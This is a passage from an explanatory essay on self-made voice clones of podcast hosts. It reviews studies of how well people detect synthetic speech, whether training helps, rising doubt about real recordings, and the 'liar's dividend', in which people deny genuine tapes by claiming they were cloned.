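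Listeners might also think of the clone and the real voice as separate. *Known-Voice Cloning* reports that hearing a familiar voice made people more aware of the mismatch between the voice and the artificial character using it. Casey Newton's subscribers, who hear in each episode that a clone is reading, could learn that the misplaced emphasis belongs to the clone. An audience that never heard this notice would have to attribute the emphasis to Newton.

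### Do people check who is speaking?

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, received a call from a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her adult daughter. He played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. According to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), she called her daughter only after the daughter failed to appear at the agreed place, and learned she was at work.

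Del Mastro was frightened and had little time to think, but people may not check under less pressure either. Some participants in *Hello, It's Me* said afterwards that it would have felt uncomfortable or wrong to comment on the interviewer's voice. That experiment dates from 2021, when few people had encountered a voice clone. If people rarely checked even then, authorised clones can't reduce checking by much, at least on calls where politeness or fear discourages it. Podcast followers have more time, and some people who saw the fake Steven Bartlett video in 2025 did suspect it.

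Erscoi and Kinnunen roughly compared an audience that welcomes synthetic voices with one that fears them. They told some of their 47 participants that the clips came from a groundbreaking communication technology, and the others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform. The warned group marked 1.9 percentage points less of the synthetic speech, with a margin of error of about nine points. The warning had no measurable benefit, though with so few participants a moderate one could have gone undetected.

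The "verified source" label made no reliable difference either. People marked 3.1 percentage points more of the synthetic speech without it, with a margin of error of about four points. Both results show how well people spot synthetic speech once they are checking for it, but the worry about ordinary clones is that people won't check in the first place.

Participants did badly in every condition. They marked only 19% of the synthetic speech, and as a group they judged all five fully synthetic clips only partly synthetic. Yet their average confidence was 71.5%. Overconfident people have less reason to ring a friend or look for the original recording, but Erscoi and Kinnunen didn't measure whether they check less often.

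### What open clones can teach

*The Perfect Scam*, a fraud podcast from the American seniors' organisation AARP, once opened with what sounded like its host, Bob Sullivan. Listeners then heard in the same voice that it was a clone made from about three minutes of his recordings, before the real Sullivan took over. Scam Detectors' *Deepfakes* (2025) did the same with its host, Jane Wakefield.

Listeners to these episodes learn that a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking, a lesson they can use without hearing any flaw in the clone. It is less clear whether exposure also trains the ear. Three recent studies tested people before and after practice:

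| Study | Practice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Players learned the answer after every clip | Further clips in the same game | 67.0% correct in the first 5 rounds | 71.0% for those who played more than 15 |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Viewers learned the answer after every video | The same videos again | 63.3% and 59.5% correct on two sets | 68.0% and 68.2% |
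| Yang and colleagues | 12 minutes of labelled recordings | New sentences by the same speakers | Sensitivity (*d′*) 0.38 | 0.54, not a significant rise |

In Müller and Choong's game, improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of the improvement may not be learning, because only 136 of the 1,768 players were left by round 50 and the better ones may have stayed longer. Players who gave themselves the top score for computing skills had a similar advantage, getting about 72% right, against 67% for everyone else.

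Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos. Half the videos in each set were fake, and the fakes in the first set had altered sound, altered pictures or both. Participants learned after each answer whether the video was real, and later judged the same videos again. In the second round, the share of fakes they mistook for real fell from 49% to 39% in the first set and from 53% to 39% in the second set. They called about a quarter of the real videos fake in both rounds.

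Hashmi's team notes that accuracy alone can't show whether participants got better at telling real from fake or just answered "fake" more readily. Sensitivity (*d′*), roughly estimated from the group averages, rose from 0.72 to 0.95 in the first set and from 0.51 to 0.96 in the second, so the gain didn't come only from greater suspicion. But participants had already heard the answers and weren't tested on new videos, so memory could explain all of it.

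Participants' forgetting matters more for self-clones. Even after learning the truth about each video, they still got about a third of them wrong, and about a fifth of their previously correct answers became wrong. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points. Someone who hears a notice on a cloned episode may well not remember months later whether that episode was real.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, came closer to testing whether training carries over to new recordings. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged whether 297 sentences were spoken by three people or by their voice clones. They then listened to nine stories of about 90 seconds, each labelled as human or AI, and judged 297 recordings of new sentences. They became slightly better at telling people and clones apart, but the change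 was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). The largest gain was on the cruder clones, which the software had made without training on the speaker's voice.

Before training, the team's main analysis of brain activity found no difference between responses to human and synthetic speech. Afterwards it found differences at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. People may therefore begin to register a difference that they can't yet use in their answers. Longer training might help them use it, but the study doesn't test this. Earlier work is mixed too. Gohsen's team reviews an experiment in which training sessions helped, while Müller and Choong cite another in which they brought little benefit.

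Listeners learn less about spotting clones from an ordinary self-clone than from any of these procedures. They hear one notice for a whole episode, with no real recording to compare it with and no test at the end. *The Perfect Scam* at least played the clone and the real host back to back. A creator who wants listeners to learn the difference could do that occasionally, though a standing promise, such as never to give stock tips, would probably protect listeners better.

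### Growing doubt about real voices

Between 2021 and 2026, the share of real recordings that players recognised in Müller and Choong's game fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share of fakes they caught hardly changed. Players were therefore calling more clips fake, the opposite of what we would expect if clones had made listeners complacent. Müller and Choong recommend that public campaigns about deepfakes warn against too much suspicion as well as too little.

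The comparison between the two years has several weaknesses:

- The players were volunteers and mostly young.
- They learned the right answer after every clip, which few people do in daily life.
- Players were anonymous, so some may have taken part in both years.
- All the clips were in English, and the game showed the more convincing fakes more often.
- The real recordings also changed, since they came from three collections in 2026, two of which researchers published after 2021.

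The game also can't show what caused the doubt. Over the same five years, people heard news of scams, used better software and came across more authorised clones, and the researchers didn't ask players about any of this. Players also didn't have to say whether anyone had authorised a voice. Someone who expects many voices to be synthetic, and doesn't mind, would answer "fake" just as often as someone who fears fraud.

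Yang's team reports a similar shift within an hour. After training, participants were readier to answer "AI". The researchers suggest that people had noticed that two-thirds of the training recordings were synthetic, or had learned to hear subtle differences. This result needs caution because the team reports that participants became more reluctant to name the target voice both when it was human and when it was AI. With only two possible answers, more reluctance to give one should mean more readiness to give the other. If people do adjust to the mixture they hear, listeners will probably doubt the real episodes of a host who uses a clone for most of them.

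### The liar's dividend

Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on tape can claim that a real recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, they argue that such denials become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. This is a drawback of using open clones to teach people that any voice can be faked, because the lesson helps liars as well as their victims.

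*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such denials in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving an inactive politician. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

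Both versions worked against written reports. They raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video, which is a small to medium effect in this field. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read no denial said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one.

The denials mostly failed to raise support when the evidence was on video. In November 2022, however, blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff's team suggests that an election had just strengthened party loyalties, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share of people who hadn't heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. The denials generally didn't reduce trust in the media.

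None of the five experiments tested audio alone. Audio gives people less to go on than video, so a denial might work better against it, but unlike a written report, audio lets them hear the person speak. The experiments also ended before voice cloning from a few seconds of audio became widely available.

People do dismiss damaging recordings as fake, with varying success. Schiff and her co-authors describe how Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In the opinion piece *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, Mbofana (2026) writes that prominent people in Zimbabwe who are caught in leaked recordings almost always blame voice cloning. The article doesn't establish which recordings are genuine, and the public mostly can't tell either.

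A denial in Sudan was far less successful. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a tweet by Ardol, a Sudanese politician, who said that footage of the paramilitary leader Hmedti was AI-generated and hinted that Hmedti was dead. He wrote that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic, and only 1.9% of the replies accepted his claim. Most rejected it, pointing to inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI couldn't produce. People who reply to a tweet aren't a fair sample of the public. A voice clone could also now reproduce the jokes and slang if someone who knew them wrote the script.

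*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on trials before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who hears a recording of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. The claim can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the liar's dividend as a matter of probability. The chance that a denial is true depends on how many recordings are synthetic and how many genuine ones carry a signed provenance record. Before the podcaster in the earlier example used his own clone, 20 of 820 clips in his voice were synthetic, so someone who picked one at random and claimed it wasn't really him speaking would have been right 2.4% of the time. With his 180 authorised clips added, the figure is 20%.

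Besides claiming that a stranger faked an embarrassing clip, the podcaster can now claim that his own clone made it from a script he never saw. Software that detects synthetic speech could disprove either claim if the clip is a real recording. If the clone did make the clip, the software couldn't show whether he had approved the script.

Signing his real recordings would make it harder for him to dismiss those as fake, but easier to dismiss the unsigned ones. If he signed 90% of the 800 genuine clips, and none of the 200 synthetic clips were signed as his own speech, 80 genuine clips and 200 synthetic ones would remain unsigned. A claim that an unsigned clip wasn't really him would then be right 71% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this a price on not signing. In practice, the disadvantage may fall on someone else. People most want to deny secret recordings,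 such as leaked phone calls, which they have no reason to sign. The person who made the recording would need a device that signs it automatically and would have to be willing to let others trace the recording.
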